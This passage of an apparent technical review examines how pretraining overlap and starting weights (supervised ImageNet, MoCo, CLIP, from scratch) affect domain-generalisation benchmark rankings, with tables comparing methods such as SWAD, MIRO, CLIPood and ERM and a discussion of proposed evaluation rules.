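The alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity did. Accuracy was close to zero for some groups of poorly aligned images and close to perfect for well-aligned ones. The pattern held across the five datasets and many fine-tuning methods. Combining the two scores gave no visible improvement over alignment alone.

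This result is partly expected, because the score uses the correct label and so measures how strongly CLIP already favours the right answer, and fine-tuning starts from that same CLIP model. The score also reflects how hard an image is. Images with a small labelled object tended to score lower, except in Terra Incognita. Pictures of cars, for example, scored lower when historical buildings took up much of the scene. Such images could be difficult for any classifier, whatever it saw in pretraining.

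On OfficeHome, Teterwak and colleagues found that accuracy correlates strongly with a test image's similarity to the fine-tuning images. Pretraining alignment is therefore not the only useful predictor, even for a network that starts from CLIP.

### Building the in-pretraining and out-of-pretraining splits

Teterwak and colleagues used the alignment score to divide each dataset into in-pretraining samples, which CLIP already matches well to their class names, and out-of-pretraining samples, which it matches badly. They first had to remove unsuitable images, because many with very low scores had the wrong label. To estimate how many, they checked random samples of up to 100 images per score range in each dataset.

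| Dataset | Wrong labels, score 0.05–0.10 | Wrong labels, score 0.10–0.15 | Wrong labels, score 0.15–0.20 | Share of dataset removed (score below 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 45% | 28% | 12% | 0.92% |
| PACS | 46% | 5% | 0% | 3.05% |
| Terra Incognita | 55% | 34% | 23% | 0.22% |
| DomainNet | 35% | 33% | 11% | 7.64% |
| VLCS | 14% | 9% | 3% | 12.41% |

They discarded images with scores below 0.15. They also discarded those above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as text, which CLIP can read. The upper cutoff removed at most 0.15% of any dataset.

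The lower cut-off is a compromise. In VLCS it removed about an eighth of the images, most of which had correct labels. These were probably some of the hardest images for CLIP, so removing them makes the out-of-pretraining group easier. In Terra Incognita the cut-off leaves many label errors in place. Between 0.15 and 0.20, 23% of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect classifier would score only about 77% on those images.

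A threshold of 0.21 splits the remaining images into two groups. Teterwak and colleagues chose this value because accuracy after fine-tuning begins to rise sharply there, and they acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective. Since the threshold depends on where existing methods start to succeed, some of the difference in accuracy between the groups results from how it was chosen. They released the individual scores so that others can choose a different threshold.

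The two groups differ greatly in size and content. For PACS, counts published for one fine-tuned model add up to 8,621 in-pretraining images and 1,065 out-of-pretraining ones, so about 86% of the original dataset is in-pretraining. Most of DomainNet's clipart is also in-pretraining, probably because clipart is so common on the web. People dominate the out-of-pretraining groups of PACS and VLCS, and markers and toys dominate OfficeHome's, so a method's score on the out-of-pretraining group depends heavily on a few classes.

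The names of the groups can also mislead. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why an image is well or badly aligned, and an out-of-pretraining image may still have a near-copy in LAION. Two results suggest that the split partly reflects how hard the images are to classify in general. Networks trained on images from the test domain itself, and so tested without a change of domain, averaged 91.0% on the in-pretraining groups and 75.8% on the out-of-pretraining groups. Networks that started from the self-supervised DINOv2 also did worse on the out-of-pretraining images of PACS (85.0%, against 97.1% on the in-pretraining images), even though a CLIP model had defined the groups. ImageNet-1K weights have no text encoder to supply an alignment score, so researchers would need a different measure for them, such as how confidently a linear probe picks the correct class.

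## How method rankings change with the starting weights

If overlap with the pretraining data raised every method's score equally, it would not affect comparisons between methods. The DomainBed default is unfair only if some methods benefit more from supervised ImageNet weights than others. Researchers can check this by running the same methods from different starting weights and comparing the resulting rankings.

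### Ten algorithms on three leaderboards

Yu and colleagues compared ERM with nine specialised algorithms on three leaderboards, each with different starting weights. The old leaderboard uses the DomainBed default, a ResNet-50 with supervised ImageNet weights. One new leaderboard uses a ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 weights and the other uses a ViT-B/16 with MoCo-v3 weights, both self-supervised. Each leaderboard gives average OOD accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. For the two largest datasets, DomainNet and NICO++, Yu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch.

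Their argument depends mostly on four algorithms:

- SWAD averages the network's weights over a stretch of training, aiming for a solution where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.
- Fishr pushes the gradients to have the same variance in every training domain.
- SagNet trains the network to rely on the content of an image and not on its style.
- RSC switches off the features the network relies on most during training, so that it has to learn to use the others.

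Of the remaining five, CORAL and MMD match features across domains, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss, and IRM trains the model to learn features that suit the same last layer in every domain.

The table shows each algorithm's lead over ERM in percentage points. The last column averages the published from-scratch scores on DomainNet and NICO++.

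| Algorithm | Supervised, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, ViT-B/16 | Random weights, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +5.5 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| GroupDRO | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
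| MMD | −3.8 | +0.2 | −4.8 | −0.4 |
| *Accuracy of ERM* | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% | 41.2% |

SWAD came first on all three leaderboards with pretrained weights. When self-supervised weights replaced supervised ones, RSC rose from seventh to second on both self-supervised leaderboards. Fishr fell from third to eighth on one and sixth on the other, and SagNet fell from fourth to ninth on both. Yu and colleagues conclude that the current protocol may be ranking methods wrongly.

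### Noise and changes of protocol

Ranks exaggerate some of these movements. On the MoCo-v3 leaderboard, only 0.2 points separate second place from sixth, and RSC climbed five places because its lead over ERM changed by 0.8 points.

With MoCo-v2 weights, RSC beat ERM on all five datasets, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, whereas with supervised weights it trailed ERM on four of them. The deficits of Fishr and SagNet are harder to distinguish from zero than RSC's lead, since the published error margins imply an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in each. That estimate is probably too low, because Yu and colleagues searched ten random settings once per algorithm and then repeated only the best one with two new seeds, so the margins don't include luck in the search.

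SagNet's score also seems to contain a misprint. Its MoCo-v2 average for OfficeHome is 59.2% on the leaderboard, but its four published domain scores average 61.2%. With the higher figure, SagNet would be only 0.1 points behind ERM.

The supervised leaderboard is also uncertain, because its ERM score on DomainNet may be too low. Its scores on four datasets come mostly from DomainBed's public results, but those for SWAD and Fishr come from their own papers. The ERM score on DomainNet is 40.9%, while *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) lists 44.0% for ERM with a ResNet-50. Using 44.0% would reduce SWAD's average lead over ERM from 3.3 points to 2.7 and the leads of Fishr and SagNet from 0.6 to zero. Training length may explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues found that 5,000 steps were too few for convergence on DomainNet. The other algorithms might also gain from longer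 training, so replacing only the ERM score is not a fair comparison. Still, leads of 0.6 points are too small to show that supervised weights favour Fishr and SagNet.

For the new leaderboards, Yu and colleagues also changed parts of the setup other than the starting weights. They trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet, used a different learning-rate schedule, and searched half as many settings as DomainBed. On DomainNet and NICO++, they held out two domains at a time, leaving four for training instead of five.

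MMD's range of penalty strengths was lowered from 0.1–10 to 0.01–1 because the training loss would not fall otherwise. MMD's old average includes a score of only 23.4% on DomainNet, with an error margin of 9.5 points, but its average over the other four datasets is within half a point of ERM's. Its rise from tenth to fifth with MoCo-v2 weights is therefore probably due to better tuning. With MoCo-v3 weights, it did badly on VLCS and NICO++ instead and returned to last place.

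NICO++ allows a better comparison because its supervised scores do not appear to come from earlier papers. On this dataset, Fishr's score relative to ERM went from +0.9 with supervised weights to −0.1 with MoCo-v2, SagNet's from +1.1 to −0.9, and RSC's from +0.6 to +3.1. These changes match the overall pattern, and those for SagNet and RSC are larger than the error margins. The number of held-out domains still differs between the two sets of runs, so the weights may not be the only cause. Running all ten algorithms from supervised weights under the new protocol would isolate the effect of the weights.

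### Correlation with training from scratch

Yu and colleagues also treated the from-scratch results as a reference and asked which leaderboard came closest to their order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and *n* is the number of algorithms. For the supervised leaderboard, the squared differences add up to 122, so ρ = 1 − 732/990 = 0.261. For MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3, ρ is 0.576 and 0.600, respectively. Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised weights are a better substitute for training from scratch, and that this confirms their lower leakage.

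Ten algorithms are too few for a precise correlation. Approximate 95% intervals run from −0.44 to 0.77 for supervised weights and from −0.05 to 0.89 for MoCo-v3. A single algorithm can also change the result substantially. CORAL ranked second on the supervised leaderboard and ninth from scratch, and this difference contributes 49 of the 122 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without CORAL, the three correlations would be 0.50, 0.80 and 0.87. Correcting SagNet's apparent misprint lowers the MoCo-v2 correlation from 0.576 to 0.50.

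The comparison is also uneven because the leaderboards average five datasets and the from-scratch results average only two. Restricting all of them to DomainNet and NICO++ gives correlations of 0.26, 0.49 and 0.71. Supervised weights had the lowest correlation in each of these recalculations, so the finding does not depend on one choice of calculation method, but the sample is small and the evidence is only suggestive.

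From-scratch results may also not be the right reference. Yu and colleagues trained these networks for 60,000 steps and used a higher range of learning rates. ERM reached 33.3% on DomainNet and 49.1% on NICO++, compared with 39.3% and 71.1% from MoCo-v2 weights. The NICO challenge winners scored much higher on their version of NICO++, apparently without pretraining, so ERM's 49.1% is probably far below the best achievable accuracy from random weights.

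Mixup did unusually well when trained from scratch. Its average over the two datasets was 46.7%, slightly above SWAD's 46.4%, although Yu and colleagues say that SWAD ranked first. Most of Mixup's lead over ERM came from NICO++, where it was 9.7 points ahead. With pretrained weights, it never led ERM by more than 2.2 points on that dataset. The challenge winners had also gained about 12 points by mixing pairs of training images.

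This is probably because a network with random starting weights needs more varied training images than NICO++ supplies, and blending images adds some of that variety. If so, the from-scratch ranking partly measures how well each algorithm works with limited data. That ability is useful, but it is different from generalising to a new domain, and it matters less for a pretrained network.

### Methods that preserve the starting weights

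Some algorithms keep the network close to its starting point. MIRO, for example, adds a term to the loss that ties the network's intermediate features to those of the pretrained network. These methods should benefit most when the starting weights are good and ordinary fine-tuning would damage them.

The next table gives a rough test based on published results. The ImageNet column comes from the list of earlier results in *ERM++*, and the CLIP column comes from the later study by Teterwak and colleagues, who used an open version of CLIP. Each entry is a method's lead over ERM in points, averaged over the five larger DomainBed datasets.

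| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet weights | ViT-B/16, CLIP weights |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| MIRO | +1.7 | +9.5 |
| SWAD | +2.7 | +6.7 |
| MIRO with SWAD | +3.9 | +11.5 |
| *Accuracy of ERM* | 64.2% | 65.5% |

SWAD was ahead of MIRO with ImageNet weights, but the order reversed with CLIP weights. The fivefold increase in MIRO's lead is hard to attribute to noise, but the architecture also changed, so the weights may not be the only cause.

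With CLIP weights, other methods lead ERM by large margins in large part because ERM does poorly. CLIP scored 71.5% without fine-tuning, 6 points more than after fine-tuning with ERM. On PACS, ERM lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 85.2%, about the same as an ImageNet ResNet-50. It also lowered accuracy on OfficeHome, DomainNet and VLCS. ERM helped only on Terra Incognita, where it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%.

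MIRO's 9.5-point lead over ERM therefore includes the 6 points that ERM had lost and a 3.5-point gain over the untuned CLIP model. That gain comes entirely from Terra Incognita, where MIRO reached 54.3%. On the other four datasets taken together, MIRO did slightly worse than the untuned model. CLIPood, a newer method, averages the original and fine-tuned weights and uses CLIP's text encoder to guide the outputs. It beat the untuned model by 6.6 points, mostly because of Terra Incognita, but it also gained 4.1 points on DomainNet and 2.9 on OfficeHome.

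ERM may have had unsuitable settings, because Teterwak and colleagues gave each method the values its developers recommended instead of running the same search for all of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that CLIP keeps more of its robustness with a low learning rate, so careful tuning might let ERM keep some of the robustness it otherwise loses, without a special method. MIRO's lead may then reflect both a reduced need for tuning and an improvement in the final network.

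### Scarce labels and a smaller backbone with ImageNet weights

An experiment with ImageNet weights gave similar results. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on OfficeHome with all the labelled training images or only a fraction of them. Their method, DCCL, trains the network to produce similar features for images of the same class across domains, and anchors the network to its pretrained features. The table gives the leads over ERM, in points, for DCCL and two earlier methods, PCL and COMEN.

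| Method | 5% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +5.2 | +5.9 | +3.0 |
| COMEN | +7.2 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| PCL | +9.6 | +6.8 | +4.0 |
| MIRO | +12.0 | +11.2 | +4.8 |
| DCCL | +16.3 | +14.6 | +5.9 |
| *Accuracy of ERM* | 41.2% | 50.2% | 67.6% |

MIRO and DCCL, which use the pretrained features during fine-tuning, had the largest leads over ERM at every label fraction. Their leads more than doubled when labels were scarce and the network depended more on pretraining. Other methods also gained on ERM, probably because ERM overfits a small training set. The results therefore fit the idea that preserving good starting weights helps, but they do not isolate that effect.

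Wei and colleagues also anchored a ResNet-18 to features from a pretrained ResNet-50 instead of its own pretrained features. Accuracy on OfficeHome fell from 67.5% to 62.6%, although the larger network should have had better features. Their method seems to work by preserving the features the network learned in pretraining, which anchoring to a different network's features does not do.

Even switching between a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 changed the order of the methods on OfficeHome. With the ResNet-50, COMEN scored 68.9%, behind SWAD (70.6%), PCL (71.6%) and MIRO (72.4%). With the ResNet-18, it scored 66.5% and beat all three. The other methods kept their order. The comparison covers one dataset and has no error margins, so it shows only that a ranking can depend on backbone size.

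### Scores on in-pretraining and out-of-pretraining samples

Teterwak and colleagues also scored each method separately on the in-pretraining and out-of-pretraining groups. They trained on the full source domains and split only the test images. The table shows each method's lead over ERM in points. MPA, a simpler method related to SWAD, averages the weights from every step after an initial period.

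| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | +7.9 | +1.1 |
| CORAL | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| SWAD | +7.5 | +4.1 |
| MPA | +8.7 | +6.0 |
| MIRO | +10.6 | +5.4 |
| MIRO with MPA | +13.0 | +10.2 |
| CLIPood | +13.6 | +10.1 |
| Training on the test domain too | +19.9 | +28.8 |
| *Accuracy of ERM* | 71.1% | 47.0% |

Most methods had larger leads on in-pretraining images than on out-of-pretraining ones. The difference is clearer as a share of the gap between ERM and networks that also trained on the test domain. MIRO closed 53% of that gap on in-pretraining images and 19% on out-of-pretraining images, while CLIPood closed 68% and 35%. On the in-pretraining images of PACS and OfficeHome, the best methods beat the networks that had trained on the test domain.

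Teterwak and colleagues infer that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. They also point out that CLIPood, which had the highest average on the unsplit datasets, had no advantage on the harder group, scoring 57.1% against 57.2% for the older combination of MIRO and MPA. But CLIPood led that combination by only 0.6 points on in-pretraining images, so the two were close on both groups.

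Terra Incognita strongly affects these averages. On that dataset, CLIPood beat ERM by 21.5 points on in-pretraining images and by 3.4 on out-of-pretraining images. On the other four datasets, its average lead was almost the same in both groups, at 11.6 and 11.8 points. MIRO's average lead on those four datasets was still larger for in-pretraining images, at 9.1 points compared with 6.2.

The split also barely changed the order of the methods. The rank correlation between the two groups, calculated from the published averages, is 0.94 across the 12 trained methods and combinations. Methods that did well on images CLIP already handled well usually did well on the others too. Separate scores are therefore more useful for measuring the size of a method's advantage than for identifying the best method. They also don't show where an advantage on out-of-pretraining images comes from, since a network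 that starts from CLIP may still use pretrained features to classify those images.

### Stronger baselines

The *ERM++* experiments suggest that a method's lead can also change with how plain ERM is trained. Teterwak and colleagues improved plain ERM by changing parts of the training that DomainBed keeps fixed. They trained until accuracy on held-out source images stopped rising, then retrained on all the source images. They also averaged the weights during training and trained the new last layer before the rest of the network.

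They also replaced the usual ResNet-50 weights, which came from a recipe they call outdated, with weights pretrained with AugMix, a strong form of augmentation. For a ViT-B, they used DINOv2 weights.

With a ResNet-50, these changes raised ERM's average over the five datasets from 64.2% to 68.9%. MIRO's gain over ERM fell from 1.7 points to 0.5, and the gain from DiWA, which averages the weights of several separately trained networks, fell from 3.8 points to 0.4. With the stronger baseline, MIRO still improved accuracy on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita but lowered it on PACS by a point.

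These gains shrank partly because ERM++ already averages weights, so a second form of averaging adds less. These totals don't isolate the effect of the AugMix weights. Still, a published lead over ERM depends on the quality of the baseline, which depends partly on the starting weights.

### Domain adaptation with stronger backbones

In domain adaptation, unlabelled images from the test domain are available during training. Kim and colleagues tested whether the best methods for this setting stay the best with newer backbones. They ran five methods on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL, two large networks with ImageNet-22K weights. Two of the methods, DANN and CDAN, train the network so that a second classifier cannot tell the domains apart. The other three, AFN, MDD and MCC, are more recent and work differently.

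The table shows average accuracy on the art, clipart and product domains of OfficeHome, with photographs as the labelled training domain. Kim and colleagues copied the ResNet-50 scores from earlier papers.

| Method | Year | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-XL, ImageNet-22K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 2016 | 63.9% | 86.7% |
| CDAN | 2018 | 69.7% | 89.5% |
| AFN | 2019 | 69.8% | 85.5% |
| MDD | 2019 | 71.7% | 86.4% |

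MDD beat CDAN by 2.0 points with a ResNet-50 but trailed it by 3.1 with ConvNeXt-XL. MCC, from 2020, reached 88.9% with ConvNeXt-XL. With both large backbones, CDAN was first or joint first among the five adaptation methods on every dataset in the study. On DomainNet, ConvNeXt-XL scored 42.8% with MDD and 45.3% without any adaptation.

The methods' developers had tuned the settings on ResNets, so unsuitable settings could produce such a reversal. To test this, Kim and colleagues varied the main setting of CDAN and of MCC on small and large networks. For each method, the best value was the same at both sizes. They report no such test for AFN or MDD, the two methods whose relative performance fell most. The architecture, network size and pretraining data all changed together, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the weights.

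Kim and colleagues also report that every adaptation method lowered accuracy on OfficeHome clipart, but this is doubtful because the scores without adaptation for art and clipart appear to be swapped in that comparison. According to the figures elsewhere in the paper, all five methods raised accuracy on clipart.

### A fully crossed experiment

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, combined 13 training objectives, including ERM, with five kinds of starting weights, four architectures and four architectural configurations, so they could change one factor at a time. In more than 410,000 runs, they trained models to recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors, and tested them on unfamiliar datasets or phone positions.

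Other objectives rarely beat ERM consistently, and self-supervised starting weights helped only in some settings. But combinations often did better than their individual parts, sometimes by more than the sum of the separate gains. Which combinations worked depended on the architecture and the kind of shift.

None of these networks classified images, so the results are not direct evidence about ImageNet weights. The design is still a useful example for image research, because comparing methods from only one set of starting weights cannot reveal whether their ranking depends on those weights.

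### Proposed evaluation rules

Researchers have proposed several changes to how domain-generalisation methods are compared, and they disagree largely because they want to measure different things. Yu and colleagues recommend the strongest weights available when the aim is to get the highest possible accuracy on the test domain. The rules they propose are for a different aim, measuring what a network learns from its training domains.

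Requiring self-supervised starting weights measures what a method learns from its training domains with less help from ImageNet labels, and it works on small datasets such as PACS. However, accuracy is lower, and every older method needs new runs because years of published results are no longer comparable. The pretraining data also still includes the ImageNet photographs. Teterwak and colleagues prefer to study CLIP weights because they consider them more realistic. Practitioners with access to better weights have little reason to give them up for a cleaner comparison.

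Training from scratch measures generalisation from the training domains alone, but Yu and colleagues could use it only on DomainNet and NICO++, the two datasets they judged large enough. It took 60,000 steps, four times as many as their pretrained networks took on DomainNet and six times as many as on NICO++. The main objection is again that few people deploy networks trained this way. Mixup's results also suggest that the best method for an untrained network may add little to a pretrained one.

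Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained network on more than one unseen domain. This addresses a different leak, the use of test accuracy to choose settings. In an invented example, setting A scores 80% and 60% on two test domains, and setting B scores 70% and 68%. Researchers who choose the better setting for each domain would report 80% and 68%, an average of 74%. If they had to use one setting for both domains, the best average they could report would be A's 70%.

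Yu and colleagues trained on three domains of DomainNet or NICO++, tested on the other three, and compared settings chosen by test accuracy with settings chosen on held-out training images. In one half of NICO++, choosing by test accuracy gained 1.26 points when each test domain could have its own settings and 0.72 when all three had to share the same ones. In one half of DomainNet, the gain fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The gain could not have grown, because shared settings can never beat the best settings for each domain.

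Holding out domains in pairs also saves computation. Combined with the smaller search, it reduced the number of networks trained to test one algorithm on DomainNet from 360 under DomainBed's rules to 36. However, each network gets less training data, and the rule is hard to apply to datasets with only four domains. Still, it is the easiest of the rules to defend as realistic, because a deployed model usually has to handle more than one new environment with the same settings.

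Teterwak and colleagues propose keeping strong starting weights but reporting separate scores for in-pretraining and out-of-pretraining samples. The separate scores show whether a method also helps with images that the starting model handles badly. This takes little extra work because the training runs stay the same. However, the groups depend on one particular CLIP model, so a different backbone needs a new split, and its results may not be comparable. Those who care about deployment could object that users need a model that works on all their images, whichever group the images belong to. Teterwak and colleagues answer that there will always be specialised data on which pretrained models fail, and that a single average hides how a method performs on such data.

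Kim and colleagues consider the standard ResNets outdated and argue that methods should work across a range of backbones. Testing on several backbones would expose methods that suit only one of them. Large networks take a lot of compute to train, but Kim and colleagues found that the best settings for CDAN and MCC carried over from small networks to large ones, which would reduce the compute needed for tuning. A rule that always requires the strongest available weights also needs frequent revision, and each revision makes older scores less useful. With web-scale pretraining, researchers also may not know which test images, or how many similar ones, the network has already seen.
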